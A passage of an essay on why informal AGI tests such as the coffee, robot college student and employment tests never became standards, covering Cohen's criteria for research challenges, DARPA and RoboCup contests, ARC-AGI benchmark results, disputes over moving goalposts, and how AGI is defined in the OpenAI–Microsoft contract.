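Adams and colleagues came close to anticipating this. They placed their scenarios on a map of human development, from infancy to adulthood, but declined to put the underlying abilities in any order. They observed that some researchers started with seeing and moving, as infants do, while others started with language and reasoning and left physical skills for later. Language models followed the second path and became good at writing essays long before anyone connected them to robot hands.

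People learn to handle cups and cupboards years before they learn calculus, so a degree is good evidence that a graduate can make coffee. A language model can pass exams without first learning those physical skills, so an examiner who wants to know what it can do in a kitchen has to test it there.

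## Why none of the tests became a standard

Nobody seems to have run the coffee, college student or employment test in full. Researchers often mention these tests but have never adopted any of them as a common measure of progress.

### What a usable challenge needs

In 2005, the computer scientist Paul Cohen asked which challenges lead researchers to build better machines, rather than whether machines can think. He called the Turing test "a goal, not a test", because researchers whose machines fail it don't learn what to fix. He compared it to a job interview after which every rejected candidate gets the same letter, with no explanation of why they were rejected.

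Cohen wanted challenges that are only slightly out of reach and get harder as entrants improve. He thought organisers should hold them every few weeks or months and keep the cost low enough for students. He also wanted scoring to be simple, repeatable and if possible automatic, and entrants to be able to see which parts of their attempt worked. He noted that machine translation research became more productive once software replaced slow human judges and scored translations, sometimes daily.

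He also preferred a machine that does many things badly to one that does a single thing well. One of his examples was the Handy Andy challenge, named after a student who sold term papers to classmates. A machine has to write a five-page report on any subject, such as Jane Austen's poetry or ways to keep children busy on a long car journey. The first reports could be terrible as long as the machine would attempt any subject. Language models later improved in roughly this way, covering almost every subject before they wrote well about any of them, and current chatbots can produce such a report in minutes.

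General intelligence is harder to test repeatedly than a single skill. In a 2009 conference paper, *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues explain that researchers can run a task lasting seconds or minutes many times and vary the conditions. This is extremely difficult when a trial lasts weeks or months, partly because the machine's behaviour depends more and more on its own experience. Two identical care robots that spent a year with different families would learn different things, so neither trial would repeat the other.

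Laird and colleagues also found it hard to separate a system's general ability from the knowledge its engineers had added for the task. A US Air Force programme had this problem when it compared only four systems on a few tasks in a single domain.

| Test | Repeatable trials | Graded difficulty | Credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Possible, but every house differs | None | None |
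| Robot college student | One trial takes years | Later courses are harder | Courses passed |
| Employment | Impractical for every job | None stated | Fraction of jobs |

The employment test measures partial progress best. The student test has a series of courses, but even the easiest is at university level, so the test could not have ranked the machines of 2012. Under Hall's rules, a robot that finds the kitchen, the coffee and a cup but spills the water gets the same result as one that never finds the doorbell. An organiser could fix this by giving points for each stage.

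The differences between homes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose one robot can make coffee in 70% of homes and another in 60%. If each visits 20 randomly chosen homes, the worse robot will win about one contest in five, and one in ten will end in a tie. Each robot would need to visit about 120 homes to reduce the chance of a wrong winner below 5%. Sending both robots to the same homes would help, but two laboratories testing their robots a year apart in different countries could not easily do that.

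In *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Park (2020) accepts that the kitchen, preschool and college student tests are sufficient but calls them intractable because they are too difficult, people have to administer them, and other researchers cannot reproduce the interactions. Park notes that a program needed 200 years of play to master the video game *StarCraft II*, which a person can master in a few years. Teaching a machine that learned so slowly would take far too much of its human teachers' time.

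The objection that the tests are too hard is weaker now than it was in 2020. Park thought they were too hard mainly because they assume that a machine can already use language, and researchers did not know how to build a machine that could learn it. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but a test that requires a machine to take a university course still takes a semester to run.

### Why the roadmap's authors held no contest

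Researchers had several chances to turn these ideas into a contest. Laird and colleagues reported on an October 2008 workshop in Michigan, where participants deliberately left specific tests to later meetings. A second workshop followed in Arizona in early 2009, and Hall proposed the coffee test at another in Tennessee that October. But the resulting roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, emphasises that its main goal was not to propose a competition.

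Adams and colleagues doubted that any successful competition could cover the whole roadmap. An organiser would have to decide which tasks mattered most or came first, and every choice would appeal more to some researchers than to others. A first round of stacking blocks, for example, would exclude groups whose systems worked only with text, while a reading task would put off roboticists. They said they would welcome a contest, but admitted that the challenge they had in mind was much less well specified than a chess match or a robot race.

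This was a reasonable decision for a small field that wanted people with very different approaches to keep working together, but it left nobody responsible for writing rules, finding judges or raising prize money.

Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, also worried that researchers may be tempted to recommend benchmarks at which their own systems are likely to excel. Rohrer thought that full agreement might be too ambitious, and that the field could instead choose several benchmarks that were useful to many people. Several benchmarks would have answered much of the roadmap's objection, because the group with the text system and the roboticists could have entered different contests.

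Researchers also had a financial incentive to do narrower work. Rohrer observes that narrowing a task and adding specialised knowledge can produce far more impressive results, which attract attention, particularly from funders. To get another three years of funding, a laboratory has to show what it achieved in the previous three. A team working towards a robot graduate could make real progress for a decade without the robot earning a degree, while a team working on image recognition could report a better score every few months.

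In his 2014 survey, Goertzel called measures of partial progress toward AGI "controversial and problematic". His student test might identify a finished AGI, but it was of little use to researchers, who were all still far from building one.

### Contests with rules and organisers

The DARPA Grand Challenge races for driverless vehicles did give partial credit. In March 2004, the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course of more than 140 miles in the shortest time. No vehicle got much farther than seven miles, but every team knew how far its vehicle had gone and what had stopped it. DARPA held another desert race in October 2005 with a $2 million prize, which five vehicles finished, and moved the contest to city streets in 2007.

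Rohrer cites these races as evidence that a well-defined challenge can attract a great deal of effort, and that several million dollars in prize money can attract more. DARPA also had a use for the result, because Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, but no customer had a comparable need for a robot that could earn a philosophy degree.

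RoboCup, an international robot football tournament, relied less on large prizes. Alan Mackworth had invented robot football in the early 1990s. The organisers wanted robots to beat the human world champions within fifty years. According to Cohen, participants elected a committee to guide each year's rule changes, which made the game a little harder, for example by removing the special lighting. The first small robots played on an ordinary table-tennis table, so teams didn't have to build a pitch, and teams without robots could play in a simulation. The 2004 Japan Open drew 150,000 spectators.

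Neither contest is a good test of general intelligence. Adams and colleagues praised the RoboCup leagues in which every team uses the same model of robot and may change only the software, because this makes results comparable. But they considered modified football too narrow for an AGI benchmark.

When every team faces the same known task, their results can be compared, but teams can also build a machine that does only that task. Hall's unfamiliar kitchen and Ng's unannounced job prevent this kind of preparation, but they make trials harder to compare.

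An organiser, a prize and annual rounds are not enough to make a test a standard. The Loebner Prize had all three, but Laird and colleagues wrote that none of its major entrants appeared to be pursuing human-level intelligence.

### ARC-AGI and its secret puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which combine a repeatable format with unfamiliar content. The kind of puzzle is public, but the organiser keeps the puzzles used for scoring secret. In the first two versions, the machine sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses puzzle games that have no instructions.

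The human standard is unusually precise. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the public on the games, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A machine that solves a level by trying everything takes more actions, so it scores lower than one that works out the rules.

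The benchmark also meets most of Cohen's requirements, since software does the scoring and each version is harder than the last. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered that year's competitions, which awarded nearly $1 million, and that all the winning programs are open source, so newcomers can build on them.

Scores have risen quickly. In the ARC-AGI-2 results published on 4 December 2026, four teams scored above 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% at its launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By December it had reached 100%, though only with extra software.

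| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard software | Adapter that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that it does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The test's games have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The work of a carer or a hospital planner has neither definite goals nor such predictable results.

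The choice of software can also change which model seems best. Fable 5.2 scores highest with the standard software, while Astra gets a perfect score with an adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the company let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported scores of about 99% with two Claude models, but these were on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

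A low score doesn't show that a model lacks ability elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% on the secret games, but it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. A good score doesn't require much generality either. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It has only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so it probably can't do much besides grid puzzles.

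ARC Prize intends the series to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, so it develops a new version as machines master the old one. ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but many may struggle with a test of invention. If so, the new version would have the same problem as the hardest tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list, which most people would fail.

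### Did critics move the goalposts?

Replacing a benchmark once machines can pass it seems unfair to some people. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes the "AI effect", where people often stop considering a task AI once a machine can do it without full intelligence. Chess is the best-known case, since few people considered Deep Blue generally intelligent after it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

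Critics may have raised the standard only because a machine had met it, in which case they will keep doing so. Or Deep Blue may have shown that chess does not require general intelligence, and people corrected their mistake. Hernández-Orallo's account supports the second explanation. He suggests that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer, because such systems contain a great deal of knowledge that their builders put in for one task.

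Laird and colleagues write that a system with some competence at chess should also be able to teach it, comment on a game, and play or even develop variants. Deep Blue could not teach a beginner or explain a game to an audience. The driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several American cities could not give a driving lesson or operate a forklift. Because these machines lacked the related abilities people had expected, it was right to stop treating chess and driving as evidence of generality.

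The complaint about moving goalposts is stronger for language models. A current chatbot can teach chess, explain a grandmaster's mistake and invent a variant. In a *Nature* commentary that Daily Nous describes, four academics argue that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by "reasonable standards". Anyone who disagrees should be able to name an ability that general intelligence requires and these systems lack. Learning a job over several months is a better candidate than any physical task.

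People have also lowered the standard for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who observed that definitions of AGI dropped the physical world while robots still struggled with it. Nilsson's list of jobs included dishwashers and roofers' helpers, but Ng's test and the best-known measures of AI at work leave out manual jobs.

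Proposers can protect themselves from this dispute by stating in advance what a pass would show. ARC Prize said before Astra succeeded that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its mind.

### AGI in a contract

Companies can give a definition of AGI legal force without researchers agreeing on it. OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology it licensed to Microsoft, its largest investor, and gave its own board the power to decide when it had reached AGI. The board was to use the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which includes no test, so a decision that could be worth billions of dollars depended on one party's judgment.

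In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more measurable condition. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than generality, but they measure something very different. A company could earn $100 billion from a program that only places advertisements, while a general machine might be so expensive to run that it made no profit.

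OpenAI and Microsoft announced revised terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end, and Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before they were due to expire in 2030.

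This removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but the announcement did not say what test the panel would use. The panel's members would therefore have had to decide whether a machine needs a body to qualify, whether it must match one person or a whole workforce, and how much human help to allow.

Public statements about AGI can be much vaguer than a formal declaration. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the "AGI era" at Astra's launch, he was making a claim about the period, not officially declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI", which also has no agreed test.

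### How lists kept the tests in circulation

Most readers learned of the informal tests through lists. MIRI published an early one, which ranked four tests, and Wikipedia's article on AGI later brought those tests to a much larger audience. Data Science Central's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI Is Hard* repeats the same four and notes that no new ones had appeared in seven years. That article is mainly about the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that compared AI with animals and, unlike the four tests, was open for entries.

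These tests spread easily because they can be described in a few words. Rohrer wanted a benchmark that someone with only a high-school education could understand, and thought a brief tagline would help with funders and the press. "Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen" is both brief and easy to understand. ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine's actions with the median for human players, which takes much longer to explain, but that matters little to researchers because software does the scoring.

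A test can appear on a list without being accepted as a standard. An undated FAQ, *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, introduces its list of tests with a warning that people might still disagree about whether a system that passed any of them was an AGI.

The tests also changed as people repeated them, and no organiser corrected the mistakes. RoboCup publishes its rules for teams to consult, but nobody maintains the rules of the coffee test, and versions of it differ on whether anyone is in the house.
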